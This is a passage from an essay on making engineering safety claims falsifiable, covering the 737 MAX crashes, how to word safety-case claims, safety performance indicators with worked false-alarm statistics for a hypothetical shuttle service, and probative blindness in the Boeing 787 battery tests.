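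The new assumption, that crews would respond correctly once warned, was testable, so it was not ad hoc in Popper's sense. If it was true, ordinary airline crews who had read the directive would regain control in time in a simulator that reproduced all the alarms of the Lion Air flight. This test could have been run before any more passengers flew on that aircraft model.

The FAA also made its own estimate of the risk in December 2018. Its analysts calculated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet if nobody corrected the software. That is one crash every two or three years for several decades, and the FAA judged the risk acceptable for the months that Boeing needed to make the correction. But any such estimate depends on how often pilots respond in time, which the first crash had put in doubt.

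On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Later that year, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, examined the assumptions about pilots in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which covers both crashes. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said "the crews did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed" (quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation). The crews had faced many alarms at once, and the NTSB found that the FAA's guidance on pilot response did not adequately allow for this.

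The second crash refuted the claim that the directive would be enough to make crews respond in time, but not the narrower claim that a crew who carried out the procedure perfectly and at once would survive. Defenders of that narrower claim can blame the pilots, whose actions the NTSB deliberately left to other investigators. But this repeats the compliance defence, and the safety assessment had to be right about what real pilots would do in a noisy cockpit, because the passengers' lives depended on it.

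After both crashes, Boeing and the FAA also suggested that the aircraft's certification had complied with the regulations, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations must be flawed. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The finding about pilots doesn't depend on that report, though, because the NTSB had published its own finding a year earlier.

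### Repair and rescue

After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX, which amounted to withdrawing the claim that it was safe to fly. Boeing then redesigned MCAS. The FAA's deputy administrator, Dan Elwell, testified that the new version would compare two sensors and could not operate if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more (Air101, 2019). He also said it could operate only once, unless the problem had been completely resolved.

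These limits rule out events that the old design allowed, and they follow from the crashes, which showed that pilots could not be relied on to keep overcoming the software. They are also easy to test. If an engineer feeds the system two readings six degrees apart and MCAS pushes the nose down, the new claim is false. Regulators spent a long time on the tests, and Business Traveler USA's *Congressional Report on 737 MAX Mismanagement Released* (2020) shows that they were still preparing the aircraft's return 18 months after the grounding. FAA pilots flew the redesigned aircraft and airline crews tried the revised procedures in a simulator before the FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020.

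The table applies the three questions about revisions to both cases.

| Response to the accident | Does it rule out anything new? | Can someone check it apart from the accident? | Does it admit that the old claim was false? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fukushima: "The wave was beyond the design basis" | No | Yes, from the record of earlier waves | No |
| Fukushima: "Other plants are different" | Only if plants that share the fault have to change or close | Yes, by comparing the plants | For Fukushima only |
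| Fukushima: "People broke the rules" | Only with a stated limit on how often staff break them | Yes, from inspections | No |
| Fukushima: "We have fixed the flaw" | Yes, if the fix is specific | Yes, by testing the fix | Yes |
| 737 MAX, 2018: warned crews will respond in time | Very little: only that warned crews do no better than others | Yes, in a simulator | No |
| 737 MAX, 2019–20: grounding and redesign | Yes, MCAS operating on conflicting readings or operating repeatedly | Yes, on a test bench | Yes, through the grounding |

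All six responses pass the second question, so that question does little to distinguish repairs from rescues. Most of the explanations referred to real waves, misconduct or gaps in training that people could investigate. The rescues fail because their defenders stayed as confident as before without accepting any new way to be proved wrong.

The redesign also does less well on the third question than it first appears to. Regulators withdrew the claim that the aircraft was safe, but someone who maintains that its certification was compliant has not admitted that the assumption about pilots was false. That admission matters beyond the 737 MAX because the FAA's guidance allowed manufacturers of other aircraft to make similar assumptions. If they overestimated how well pilots would handle some other emergency, fixing MCAS does not correct that error.

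When an assumption is tested also matters. The 2018 directive might have counted as a repair if the FAA had grounded the aircraft, tested warned crews in a simulator, and let it fly again only if the crews coped. Grounding an airliner is expensive, and regulators can't do it after every incident. But when an accident has just cast doubt on an assumption, and another failure of that assumption could kill everyone on board, those who want to keep the aircraft flying should have to test the assumption first.

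## How to word a claim so that it can be checked

To test a claim, people need to know what result would count against it, and that depends on its wording. Engineers who write safety cases have published a good deal of advice on wording, mostly about grammar and vague terms. A claim can meet the formal requirements in this advice and still be impossible to refute.

### What the guidance asks for

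The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) requires each goal box in a GSN diagram to contain a single proposition, with a noun phrase as its subject and a verb phrase that asserts something about it. "System X can tolerate single component failures" qualifies, but "brake testing" does not, because it is neither true nor false. Adelard similarly describes a goal as a claim that people can assess as true or false.

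SCSC also warns against ambiguity. A British reader would take "A warning light shall flash momentarily" to mean that the light will flash briefly, and an American would take it to mean that the light will flash soon. A light that comes on at once and stays on for a minute would violate the requirement only on the British reading. The standard lists 14 words, including "normal", "effective" and "timely", that authors should define "in verifiable terms" whenever they use them.

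The shuttle company's sentence, "the shuttle is designed to avoid credible pedestrian hazards", would pass these checks because it is a proposition with a subject and a verb and contains none of the 14 words. The list, which is not presented as complete, leaves out "safe", "adequate" and "credible". One of the standard's own examples uses "credible", in the assumption that "all credible hazards have been identified".

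The 2013 edition of the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 15026, the international standard on assurance, defined a claim as a true-or-false statement that limits the values of a clearly defined property, and the uncertainty about those values, for a stated duration and under stated conditions. The company's sentence has no limit, duration or conditions, so it isn't a claim by this definition.

The guidance also differs on how precise the top-level claim has to be. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, which the British Ministry of Defence publishes, calls for a clear and unambiguous claim. But its example, that a system is "tolerably safe and delivers sound environmental performance", leaves "tolerably" and "sound" undefined and combines two claims. SCSC would split it, so that if the system turned out to be safe but environmentally harmful, readers could tell which claim was false. In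 *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which uses the CAE notation, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) expect the upper claims to be vague and the lower ones to become specific enough for evidence to support them directly.

Assurance 2.0, a later development of CAE by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, separates a claim about what somebody measured from a claim about what the measurement is supposed to show. For example, SARS's *Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, a chapter of a reliability manual, includes a sample goal that an analysis "has shown that the item has a predicted reliability of 95%". This goal can still be true if the item fails half the time, because the analysis did predict 95%. The claim that the item *works* 95% of the time therefore needs to be a separate goal.

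A definition can also be as vague as the term it defines. A company that defines "credible" as "reasonably plausible" still hasn't said what would count as credible. Attwood, Conmy and Kelly (2014) propose a controlled lexicon for safety arguments, using a system in which every concept in a formal definition needs its own definition. This is tedious, but it would immediately show that "reasonably plausible" needs defining too.

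### Why a true-or-false sentence can still be untestable

"Some configuration of this system is safe" is a proposition, but no accident can refute it, just as no accident can refute "the shuttle can be stopped". The company can always say that a different configuration would have been safe. The claim is also nearly useless even if true, since removing the shuttle's wheels would probably be enough to make it true.

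SCSC comes close to this point when it criticises the claim that "some hazards have been identified" as true but uninteresting, because it does little to support a convincing argument. The falsifiability objection is that once an engineer has identified one hazard, the claim is true, and nothing she later discovers about the hazards she missed can make it false.

### Seven things to specify

A company can avoid most of these problems by answering seven questions before it publishes a safety claim:

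1. **Subject and version:** Which vehicles is the claim about, and what software are they running?
2. **Property:** What will they do or not do?
3. **Limit:** How much, or how often, before the claim is false?
4. **Conditions of use:** Where and in what circumstances does the claim apply?
5. **Period:** When does it start and end?
6. **Data source:** Which records will show whether it is true?
7. **Who decides:** Who applies the definitions and does the counting?

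The ISO definition already covers the property, limit, conditions and period. The version matters because tests of an earlier version of a program may not be relevant to a later one, as SCSC points out. The last two questions are about how to settle disputes, since the wording alone can't settle them.

The shuttle company could replace its sentence with two claims:

- **Claim A:** "From 1 March to 31 August 2027, the six shuttles on route R, running software version 4.2, touch no pedestrian while the road is free of snow and ice."
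- **Claim B:** "In the same period and conditions, these shuttles fail to start braking within half a second in at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrian encounters."

The company defines an encounter as a person on foot entering the lane less than 15 metres ahead of a moving shuttle. It also names an assessor, chosen by the town, who will count touches and encounters from the shuttles' logs and from unedited video of every trip. For each answer, the table gives an event that now counts as evidence against the company but might not have refuted the old sentence.

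| Item | What the company now says | An event that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and version | All six shuttles, with software 4.2 | One shuttle touches someone while the other five have perfect records |
| Property | Touching a pedestrian; starting to brake late | A shuttle brushes a man's coat and he walks away unhurt |
| Limit | No touches; at most 1 late start in 10,000 encounters | The eighth late start in 72,000 encounters |
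| Conditions of use | Route R, with no snow or ice | A shuttle touches someone at night in heavy rain |
| Period | 1 March to 31 August 2027 | A shuttle touches someone on the first morning, before the staff have settled in |
| Data source | Logs and unedited video; a trip without both counts as a late start | The recorder fails on eight trips |
| Who decides | The named assessor | The assessor counts a late start that the company's engineers blame on a faulty clock |

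Some of these answers also remove potential falsifiers, since Claim A does not cover September, snow or software version 4.3. But the reader can see exactly what the company has left out.

It is better to limit a claim by conditions the company cannot control, such as ice, and to make promises about the things it can. The company controls a shuttle's speed, for example. If it added "while travelling at up to 20 km/h" to the claim, and a shuttle went too fast and hit someone, the condition would excuse a collision that ought to count as a failure.

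The data source can hide evidence that would refute a claim. Suppose the assessor had only the logs, and the logs recorded an encounter whenever the shuttle's sensors detected a pedestrian. A pedestrian the sensors missed would not appear in the logs as either an encounter or a late start. The logs would omit the worst failures, so Claim B would look better as the sensors got worse. The assessor needs the video to find the pedestrians the sensors missed.

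Claim B is about what the assessor counts during six months, so it needs no separate rejection rule. With 72,000 encounters, it allows seven late starts, and an eighth refutes it. But the count is an imperfect guide to the shuttles' true failure rate. If that rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, there would still be about a 43% chance of eight or more late starts, so a sensible company would want its shuttles to be well inside the limit. If the rate were twice the limit, the shuttles would have only about a 3% chance of passing. Claim B is therefore a fairly severe test for shuttles that are twice as bad as promised, but not for those that are only slightly worse.

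### Limits, values and fallible knowledge

Somebody has to choose the figure of 1 in 10,000, and nobody can use a log to check that it is the right one. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, argue that a safety claim is still descriptive, because people make the value judgements earlier, when they set the threshold for "safe enough". In their example, whether a lift's cables are 100 times stronger than they need to be is a question of fact, even though it takes a value judgement to decide whether the rules should have required 1,000 times.

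This account fits Claim B better than it fits many real safety claims. The company's original sentence sets no threshold, so it leaves the value judgement to whoever interprets the sentence after a collision, when the company has most to lose. Kaas and Habli also accept that two people may disagree about whether the same evidence meets a threshold, so even a numerical limit needs someone to apply it.

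Kaas and Habli also hold that a company with a good safety case can claim to *know* that its system is safe, although such knowledge is fallible. On their account, a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, such as reading and understanding test results. In February, the company can say that it knows Claim A is true and still say what would prove the claim wrong. If a shuttle touches someone in April, the company didn't know that Claim A was true, however good its reasons were.

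The requirement of a reliable process is harder to meet. An assessor who predicts braking performance every six months gradually builds a record of being right or wrong. Nobody can build such a record for the accident rates claimed for reactors, so it is doubtful that anyone can know, in this sense, that those rates are correct.

### Abstract claims at the top

The town still wants to know whether the shuttle is safe enough, and neither Claim A nor Claim B answers that question. SCSC would allow even "System X is safe" as a top-level claim, because it leaves the definition of "safe" to the supporting argument.

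Letting an argument define the terms of the claim it supports can go wrong. In SCSC's worked example, the claim is that a factory press is "acceptably safe to operate". The argument beneath it lists three hazards, all of which involve trapping the operator's hands or upper body, and three sets of rules that the press must comply with. If this argument defines "safe", a press that complies with the rules but injures someone in some other way is still safe by definition. An author who wants "safe" to mean more than this needs a further claim that covers unlisted harms.

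The top-level claim in Goemans and colleagues' template is about unacceptable risk. It gives no number because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for advanced AI, and they admit that this leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Under this claim, they split the risk into areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. They add a claim that the list includes every major area and that risks which are acceptable separately do not add up to an unacceptable total. A serious harm in an area missing from the list would refute that added claim.

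The argument also has to include a rule for what happens to the top-level claim when a lower one fails. In GSN, the arrows between claims mean that if the lower claims are all true, the higher one is true as well. It doesn't follow that the higher claim is false if a lower one is. Suppose the assessor counts 20 late starts but nobody gets hurt. Claim B is false, but the company can still maintain that the shuttle is safe enough. Rushby holds that a claim is true only if all its supporting subclaims are true, so the company's claim would be false too. This seems too strong, because a system can be safe for reasons that its safety case doesn't mention.

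The company should therefore write down which failures would defeat the top-level claim. For example, it could say that "the shuttle is safe enough for route R" is false if Claim A or Claim B is false, or if anyone goes to hospital because of an accident that the other claims don't cover. One missed brake inspection would not defeat the top-level claim, but after three in a month the company could no longer use its maintenance records to support that claim.

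A specific reason to doubt part of an argument is called a *defeater*, and the 2021 GSN standard added symbols for showing one. A dashed arrow marks a challenge, and a cross marks the claim, piece of evidence or link between them that the challenge has defeated. SCSC warns reviewers to challenge the right part of the argument. If a company tested its brakes only on a dry track, the test report may be accurate but doesn't support a claim about wet roads, so the cross belongs on the link between the report and the claim.

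### Precise claims that miss the harm

A company can answer all seven questions and still produce a claim that hardly matters. SCSC's example is "The system is safe on Tuesdays", which might not justify using the system on other days.

Claim A has a less obvious version of the same fault. Its six months end in August, before the wet leaves that doubled the shuttle's braking distance. It also covers only people on foot, so no number of collisions with cyclists would refute it. A company that knows where its shuttle performs badly can word the claim to exclude those cases, and the result will look more rigorous than the vague sentence it replaced.

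Narrowing a claim is often honest, however. SCSC advises authors whose evidence is inadequate to admit its limitations and reduce their claims to match. But it matters whether the company narrows the *service* as well. Claim A leaves out no autumn passengers if the shuttles stay in the depot from September to February, but if they run all year, people crossing the road in October face a risk that the company has made no claim about.

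The town can measure how much a claim leaves out. Suppose its records show 30 pedestrian injuries on route R over ten years, 18 of them between September and February. Claim A then covers the months when the other 12 injuries, or 40%, happened, and the company should print that percentage next to the claim. It would help even more if the town listed the harms it cared about before the company started drafting the claim.

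### Measures that replace the goal

Claim B has a different weakness. The town cares about injuries, but these are too rare to reveal much in six months, so the company counts late braking instead. Engineers under pressure to meet the limit could make the shuttle brake for every pigeon and shadow. Late braking would almost disappear, but standing passengers would fall over and cars behind would run into the shuttle. Claim B would then be true even though the street might be more dangerous than before.

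Tests of AI models raise the same difficulty. One of the lower-level claims in Goemans and colleagues' template is that a model scored no higher than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" baseline on a set of tasks in finding software vulnerabilities. This stands in for the claim that the model can't make attackers more capable. It can do so only if the tasks and the way testers run them are representative of real attacks. Goemans and colleagues state this as a separate claim that needs its own evidence from experts or baseline experiments. A model might also fail every task alone but still help a novice, so the template allows for experiments that measure how much people improve with the model's help.

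The shuttle company should likewise give a reason that someone could refute for using late braking as a measure of danger. It might claim that in most cases when a shuttle passes within half a metre of a pedestrian, it has braked late. If the assessor's video shows 40 such near misses, and the shuttle braked on time in 35 of them, that claim is false. The company would then have to find out what those 35 had in common, such as shuttles passing crowded bus stops too fast, and write a new claim about that.

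## Safety performance indicators as refutation conditions stated in advance

A safety case might claim that a shuttle brakes late in at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrian encounters. That claim could turn out to be false in any month, but nobody will notice unless someone counts the late stops and has agreed to act on the result. Engineers who work on automated vehicles do this with *safety performance indicators* (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case, and crossing the threshold shows that the claim is false.

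### A metric, a threshold and a claim

Aviation has long used safety performance indicators. ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, makes these indicators part of the safety case. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still listed as the most recent in June 2026. It extended the standard to driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

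The standard at first described SPIs only as performance metrics related to safety, so engineers could use the name for almost anything they measured. In 2021 Philip Koopman, an engineer who helped write the standard, and his colleague Aaron Kane proposed a more specific definition. They said an SPI compares a measured value with a threshold and must be tied to a particular safety case claim, which is false if the value crosses the threshold. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, attribute this definition to the standard itself.

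By this definition, most of what a shuttle company measures is not an SPI. Passengers care how smoothly the shuttle takes corners, but no claim in the safety case depends on it. "Camera 1 misses 1% of pedestrians" is about safety, but it becomes an SPI only when the company states how many misses the shuttle can tolerate, given its other sensors, and which claim is false if camera 1 misses more.

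In Popper's terms, a company that publishes an SPI names some, but not all, of the claim's potential falsifiers in advance and commits to looking for them. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its SPI stays within the threshold. An SPI that stays within its threshold is therefore evidence for the claim only to the extent that it would have crossed the threshold if the claim were false.

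The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which are meant to warn of it. Injuries and collisions are lagging indicators, while late braking, near misses and unexpected activations of a backup system are leading ones. Ratiu and colleagues report that the standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. Leading indicators let people refute part of a safety case before anyone gets hurt, but only if what they measure does lead to harm.

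### Indicators drawn from assumptions

A large safety case contains far more claims than anyone can monitor, so engineers have to choose which ones to monitor. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) proposes starting with the assumptions engineers relied on when they judged the system safe.

One of her examples is the mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a device that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers assumed that pilots would obey TCAS over an air traffic controller, and that airlines would train them to. The wider system also assumed that two controllers would be on duty. For some time before the collision, the Swiss control centre had not kept two controllers on duty at night, and one of the airlines had not been training its pilots to put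 TCAS first. Anyone with the staff rota and the training syllabus could have discovered both facts, but apparently nobody was responsible for checking the training, or nobody did.

For each indicator, Leveson wants a written record of the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if it is false. She wants the response planned beforehand because people tend to explain away warnings that conflict with other goals. For the same reason, she suggests that an independent group, rather than the project's managers, may have to do the monitoring.

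The shuttle company assumes that the town will sweep up fallen leaves. It could have someone photograph five stops at eight o'clock every autumn morning, and limit the shuttles to 10 km/h for the day if any photo shows leaves on the road. This indicator requires no statistics, and it would give a warning before the first shuttle skidded.

Leveson chooses which assumptions to watch by asking whether they could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, not how likely they are to fail. This is a good remedy for the misuse of "credible", because a hazard that engineers have dismissed as improbable can still be checked. But it makes the list long. Leveson reports that Ioannis Dokas and his colleagues tried a related method at a drinking-water plant and found 43 warning signs, of which the staff had been using only six. The plant's managers and staff thought 14 of them important enough to add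 to their safety system. This suggests that the method finds signs people have overlooked, but not that the signs predict accidents. Leveson found it manageable to document the assumptions behind TCAS, but she says this evidence is anecdotal.

### From an indicator to the risk of an accident

Leaves at a bus stop show that an assumption has failed, but not how much more dangerous the shuttle has become. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) of NASA's Ames Research Center connect indicators to a model of risk to assess that increase. Their indicators specify an exposure as well as a metric and a threshold, for example "at most two failures in ten taxi operations".

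The model uses a bow-tie diagram, with the causes of a hazard on the left, the hazard in the middle and its consequences on the right. Between them are barriers, measures meant to stop one event from leading to the next. The model calculates the probability of the accident from the probability of each cause and the probability that each barrier works.

Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the runway's center line. One barrier disengages the network when it can't be trusted, for instance when something obscures the line. In 32 flight tests this barrier failed eight times, so they estimate that it works 75% of the time. They then suppose that operators leave the network engaged for longer to get more aircraft through, and that the barrier fails in four of the next ten operations in the relevant conditions.

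Four failures exceed the threshold of two, so the claim about the barrier is false. But when Denney and Pai update the model, their estimate for the barrier falls only from 75% to 71%. The estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, which stays in the same official risk category. If the operators then relax the emergency brake too, the chance rises to about 24 in 100,000, an unacceptable level. The risk could rise this far without any aircraft leaving the runway. Denney and Pai call the gradual loss of safety margins *practical drift*, and they recommend tracking the ratio between the current risk and the approved one, because risk can rise by 50% without leaving a broad category.

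The model helps determine how much a false lower-level claim matters to the top-level one, which a plain list of SPIs does not. Its numbers are invented for illustration, though, and ten operations can prove little. A barrier that still worked exactly 75% of the time, as in the tests, would have about a 47% chance of failing three or more times in ten operations, which would trigger the indicator even though nothing had changed.

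### Choosing the shuttle's threshold

Suppose the shuttle service has grown to 25 vehicles, which together have 50,000 pedestrian encounters a month. The company claims that its shuttles brake late in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters over the long run. If the true rate is exactly this limit, we should expect five late stops a month. The actual number will vary by chance, so the company and the town have to decide how many are too many.

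The table shows four possible thresholds, assuming late stops occur independently. A false alarm is a month in which the count reaches the threshold even though the true rate is only at the limit.

| Late stops needed to raise the alarm | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Doubled rate caught in a given month | Doubled rate caught within three months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
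| 6 or more | 38% | 99.7% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 8 or more | 13% | 82% | 78% | 99% |
| 10 or more | 3% | 32% | 54% | 90% |
| 12 or more | 0.5% | 6% | 30% | 66% |

Ten seems a reasonable choice. It would usually catch a doubled rate within a season. A company whose shuttles were exactly at the limit would get a false alarm about one year in three, but it could largely avoid false alarms by running a safer service than it has promised. At half the permitted rate, it would get one about every 300 years.

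Ten late stops can occur by chance even if the claim is true, so the threshold is a rejection rule. The company agrees in advance to treat the claim as refuted if the count reaches ten.

Smaller increases are harder to catch. If the true rate is 50% above the limit, the count reaches ten in only about 22% of months. The company could add a second indicator that raises the alarm if the yearly total reaches 76 late stops, compared with the 60 that the limit implies. This would give a false alarm in about 3% of years and catch the 50% increase about 94% of the time, but the town might have to wait a year for the result.

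Late stops may not be independent either. One foggy week could cause six of them, and the risk of a false alarm would then be higher than the figure in the table. But if the company's claim covers fog, it can't dismiss the fog as bad luck.

Adding indicators also increases false alarms. If 20 independent indicators each have a 3% chance of a false alarm in a given month, nearly half of all months will have at least one. People soon learn to ignore such frequent false alarms, so a company is probably better off with a few indicators it will act on than with dozens it will ignore.

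### Reducing confidence by degrees

Some engineers would prefer a crossing to lower people's confidence in a claim without refuting it outright. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide the total weight of opinion about a claim between belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour and *s* against, they set

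belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

One test of this method used software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. A monitor checks ten video frames at a time and counts a frame as bad if the software misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. If three of the ten frames are bad, belief that the indicator holds is 0.58, disbelief is 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.17. The method then combines this result with the existing opinion about the claim and applies an extra penalty for the bad frames. In a simulation, belief in the claim dropped when the software missed cones and slowly recovered afterwards.

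Herd and Heinemann deliberately avoid a Bayesian update for the penalty, because nine good frames and one bad one could leave people more confident than before, and they want any bad frame to count against the claim at once. This makes sense for an early warning, but the company still has to decide how much disbelief is enough to slow the vehicle down or take it off the road. The slow recovery also suits a claim about a rate better than a claim that something never happens, because a single occurrence makes the latter false however many good frames follow.

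### How indicators fail

Relying on SPIs involves a further argument, which Ratiu and colleagues set out so that people can criticise it. They argue that a set of SPIs keeps a safety case valid if the company has defined enough good indicators, collects and analyses crossings in time, and responds adequately. They list ways each of these conditions could fail, and propose *meta-SPIs*, which indicate whether the other indicators work. One detects new crossings that arrive before engineers have finished analysing earlier ones, and another detects repeated crossings after a supposed repair. Ratiu and colleagues describe this as initial work and had not yet tested the meta-SPIs in practice.

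The most blatant failure is to move the threshold. In 1984 a gas leak from Union Carbide's pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The operating manual called for refrigeration to keep the chemical at a safe temperature. Leveson reports that the plant had turned off the refrigeration unit, probably to save money, and raised the threshold for its temperature alarm. The higher threshold did not make the chemical any safer, and it removed an early warning that the tank was warmer than the safety rules allowed.

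Indicators also miss events that the sensors don't record. If the shuttles' logs contain only half of the late stops, a fleet at twice the permitted rate will log about five a month, the same as a fleet at the limit with perfect logs. The alarm will then sound in 3% of months instead of 54%. Herd and Heinemann avoided this problem because their simulator had the position of every cone, but no such data exists for the people on a real street. The company can count how often one sensor misses a person whom two others detect, but someone has to watch a sample of the video to find people whom all three miss.

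Some measurements fail because nobody has said which claims they could refute. Leveson writes that NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month on the Space Shuttle just before the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, and that none of them helped predict it. An engineer who sees one of 600 numbers get worse has little reason to stop a launch unless somebody has already written down which safety claim the change would contradict.

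Finally, the worst harms may be too rare to count. Suppose the company claims at most one serious injury in 10 million encounters. Its 25 shuttles would take nearly 17 years to have that many encounters. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, there would be only about one serious injury every 20 months. The company has to rely on leading indicators such as late braking, and therefore on the claim that late braking predicts injuries.

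That claim needs an indicator too. Ratiu and colleagues propose a meta-SPI that detects losses that occur when no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold. If shuttles injure three people in months with hardly any late stops, the company is probably measuring the wrong thing. UL 4600 also recommends comparing the predictions of leading metrics with later outcomes. This comparison takes longest for the rarest harms, which most need a leading indicator.

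### What to settle beforehand

A threshold is of little use if the company can decide after a crossing which data count or what to do about it. The company could publish the following notice before the service starts, much as an AI company might publish the test results that would make it withdraw a model:

"If the town's assessor counts ten or more late stops in a calendar month, we will withdraw our braking claim and limit every shuttle to 10 km/h from the next morning. If this happens twice in a quarter, we will suspend the service. The assessor will use the logs and unedited video of every trip. Only the town may relax these rules, and not for a month that has already begun."

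The notice specifies the threshold, the data, the response and who may change them. Its two-stage response allows for false alarms. A fleet at the limit would have two crossings in the same quarter about 0.3% of the time, compared with 56% for a fleet at twice the limit. Slowing the shuttles after one crossing causes little disruption, while suspending the service after two causes much more but is unlikely to be a mistake. Ratiu and colleagues similarly describe responses ranging from lower speeds to restricted areas to grounding the whole fleet.

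The notice still omits exposure. If the company cuts its winter service to 20,000 encounters a month, the limit implies only two late stops, and even a fleet at twice the limit would reach ten in less than 1% of months. The company should therefore publish a threshold for each level of exposure.

The notice also sets no conditions for reinstating the company's claim. One month below ten is not enough, since a fleet whose rate is twice the limit stays below ten in 46% of months, and the lower speed might explain the improvement. The company should have to identify a cause, correct it and pass a new test that it would probably fail if the rate were still too high.

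### Changing a threshold openly

Engineers can reasonably reply that thresholds chosen before a service starts are partly guesses. A company that could never revise them would be stuck with its early mistakes and would have a reason to choose lax ones. Leveson wants organisations to review their indicators periodically. According to Ratiu and colleagues, UL 4600 requires companies to consider updating SPIs when they assess the effects of a software update.

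Changing the alarm threshold is different from changing the claim. If traffic doubles to 100,000 encounters a month, a system operating exactly at the limit would average ten late stops a month, and an alarm set at ten would sound in more than half of all months. Raising the threshold to 17 brings false alarms back to about 3% and catches a doubled rate of late stops in 78% of months, more than before traffic grew. The company still promises at most 1 late stop in 10,000 encounters. If it changes the promise to 1 in 5,000, it has weakened its claim and should say so.

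When better equipment detects more failures, the higher count is evidence against the original safety claim, not a reason to relax the threshold. Suppose a new camera reveals late stops that the old one missed, and the monthly count rises from five to nine. The company might want a higher threshold because the shuttles are no worse than they were, but they were always braking late more often than the company thought.

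Denney and Pai leave the principles for changing thresholds to future work, but their taxiing example contains a useful rule. When operators relax a barrier, the metric should still count failures to meet the original requirement. The shuttle company could follow this rule by reporting its results against both the old and the new thresholds for a year. It should also leave any earlier crossing on the record and publish a reason for the change other than having crossed the old threshold.

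The rules for tightening a threshold can be less strict. If the company learns that late stops are more dangerous than it thought, it should lower the threshold at once, because waiting until the next month would expose more people to the risk.

Even open and well-argued changes can add up. Suppose the town agrees to relax the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,000, then to 1 in 6,000, and then to 1 in 4,000. No single step raises the permitted rate of late stops by more than half, but the final rate is two and a half times the limit the company first promised. This is practical drift in the limit itself, and the town will see it only if it compares each proposal with the first limit as well as the latest.

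## Safety work that could not have changed anyone's mind

Suppose the shuttle company claims that its brakes have no hairline cracks, and an inspector photographs the brakes every week with a camera whose pictures are too blurred to show one. The claim is falsifiable, and after a year the company has fifty clean reports to support it, but the inspector would have written the same reports if every brake had been cracked.

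Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, call an activity *probatively blind* if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems. The term applies to a particular activity on a particular occasion, so photographing brakes might be probatively blind in one case but useful in another where the camera is better.

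### Ruling out other failures

Rae and Alexander looked for probative blindness in the official reports on four disasters. They listed the safety activities that each report mentioned and set aside those that had failed in some other way:

- Nobody carried out the activity. For example, the shuttle company never tested the brakes on wet leaves.
- The activity changed people's beliefs, but they didn't act effectively on them. The managers learned that the brakes were weak and ran the shuttle anyway.
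- Nobody meant the activity to reveal anything, as with a safety poster.
- The activity had nothing to do with the accident, such as an inspection of the doors before a braking failure.

The remaining activities were supposed to provide information about a cause of the accident, but left the decision makers' beliefs about it unchanged.

Rae and Alexander look for unchanged beliefs rather than false ones because people can usually tell only in hindsight which beliefs were false. But an unchanged belief isn't always a bad sign. If the shuttle passes a demanding brake test, managers who already trusted the brakes may be right to keep trusting them, provided they would have changed their minds if the brakes had been bad. Rae and Alexander counted only activities connected with a cause of the accident, so we know that in their cases there was a problem to find.

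They also had to assume that people acted reasonably on their beliefs, because actions alone can't show whether someone failed to see a danger or saw it and didn't care.

### The Boeing 787's batteries

In January 2013, a battery caught fire on a Boeing 787 parked in Boston, and nine days later another failed in flight. In both cases, a short circuit in one cell had overheated the cells next to it.

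In 2006, the Japanese manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through a battery cell to test whether a short circuit would spread or start a fire. It concluded from this one documented test that neither would happen. American investigators later found that GS Yuasa had not run the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature and had used a development unit rather than the final design.

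GS Yuasa also scanned every finished battery for debris and wrinkles in the cell windings. It rejected fewer than 1% of them, but the investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show either defect.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend a way of weighing evidence that makes the problem with these scans clear. If *e* is the evidence and *c* the claim, one measure of the evidence's weight is

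[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Suppose 99% of sound batteries pass the scan. If the scanner can't see defects, 99% of defective batteries pass too, and a pass has zero weight. If only 20% of defective batteries passed, the weight would be about 0.66. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating the weight, but asking how often a defective battery would pass would have been enough here.

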